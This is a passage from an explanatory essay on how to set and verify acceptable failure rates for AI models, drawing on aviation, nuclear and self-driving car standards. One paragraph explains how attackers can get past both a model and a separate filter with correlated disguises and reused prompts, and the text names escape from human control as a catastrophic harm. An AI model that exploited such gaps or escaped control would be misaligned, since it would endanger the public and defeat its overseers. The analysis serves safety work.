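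n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ r

Several of the earlier estimates use this rule of three. If one event occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 ÷ r.

| Limit | Trials needed with no events | Trials needed with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 950,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

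If it costs one cent to generate and grade a reply, testing for a failure rate of one in 10,000 costs $300, and testing for one in a billion costs $30 million. A large developer could afford either, but the grader's errors are a bigger obstacle. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the larger test produces 300,000 false alarms for people to check.

A good model can also fail such a test by chance. A model whose true rate is half the limit would finish the test without an event only 22% of the time. A model needs a true rate of about one twenty-eighth of the limit to have a 90% chance of doing so.

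Present methods cannot measure rates anywhere near as low as one in a billion. OpenAI's deployment simulation can measure behavior down to a rate of one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behavior just below that rate would still occur almost 5,000 times a day. The version that uses public chats is less sensitive. OpenAI replayed roughly 100,000 of these chats, and finding no events in a sample of that size rules out only rates above about one in 33,000.

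Aviation engineers can't prove by observation that aircraft meet their limit either. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. The British tolerability document gives a simplified nuclear example. If a reactor's main feedwater pumps fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown fails once in 100,000 demands, both fail together about once in 10 million years.

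That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so aircraft engineers look for common causes, such as a fire that could disable two systems at once. Assuming independence is harder to justify when someone is trying to get past an AI model's safeguards. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one of 10,000 attempts and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 10,000. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 100 million succeeds. If the disguises that fool the model also fool the filter half the time, one in 20,000 succeeds. Attackers can also search for the few prompts that work and reuse them, so even billions of ordinary conversations would be weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed.

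### How safe does the public want automated cars to be?

People often want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. The answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

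Waymo's cars have about a fifth to a sixth of the human rate of injury crashes, so on that measure they meet the demand for cars four to five times as safe as human drivers. Being a hundred times as safe would mean fewer than 0.04 injury crashes per million miles, which is probably unachievable while human drivers can still run into stationary robotaxis.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three experiments with 4,566 participants to study why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Many people think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver seems less safe to them than their own driving. They also distrust algorithms, and the researchers found both attitudes hard to change. Surveys like these help predict whether people will buy or ride in the cars, but they are a weaker basis for a legal limit because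 the answers partly reflect people overrating their own driving.

In *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing automated cars on American roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated hundreds of possible futures, with different rates of adoption and improvement. Waiting never saved lives in the long run, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

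That result partly follows from the assumptions that the cars start out 10% safer, which saves lives at once, and then keep improving. It is still a strong argument against demanding near perfection, and it doesn't depend on any one forecast of how fast the technology develops. Its main weakness, based on the surveys, is that people may not ride in cars that are only 10% safer, even if a regulator allows them.

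### Which harms need a fixed limit?

Kalra and Groves's argument holds because people die in ordinary crashes while regulators wait. It also applies to other harms that humans already cause at a measurable rate, such as missed diagnoses or wrong advice about a deadline. For these harms, comparing the model with humans is usually a better test than a fixed limit, which can keep out a model that makes fewer errors than the people it would replace.

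A fixed limit makes more sense for catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic or escapes human control. People can't recover from some of these events and learn from them, and a model's escape has no human equivalent to compare it with. Comparing marginal risk doesn't solve the problem, because several developers can each add a little risk and together reach a total that nobody should accept. People lose the benefits of a model that is held back, but the British framework treats some risks as too high whatever the benefits.

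Many harms call for both a comparison and an absolute limit. A medical chatbot could be required to make fewer serious errors than the clinicians it replaces and also to stay below a maximum rate of serious errors for every group of patients, because its average could be good even if it failed dangerously for a few groups.

Catastrophic harms most need an absolute limit, but nobody can run enough trials to verify that a system meets one. A number can still be useful as a design target, because developers who set one have to state their assumptions about attackers, safeguards and use, which outsiders can then challenge. Developers could also adopt aviation's rule about single failures without agreeing on any number. Under that rule, if one safeguard fails, another must still prevent the catastrophe.
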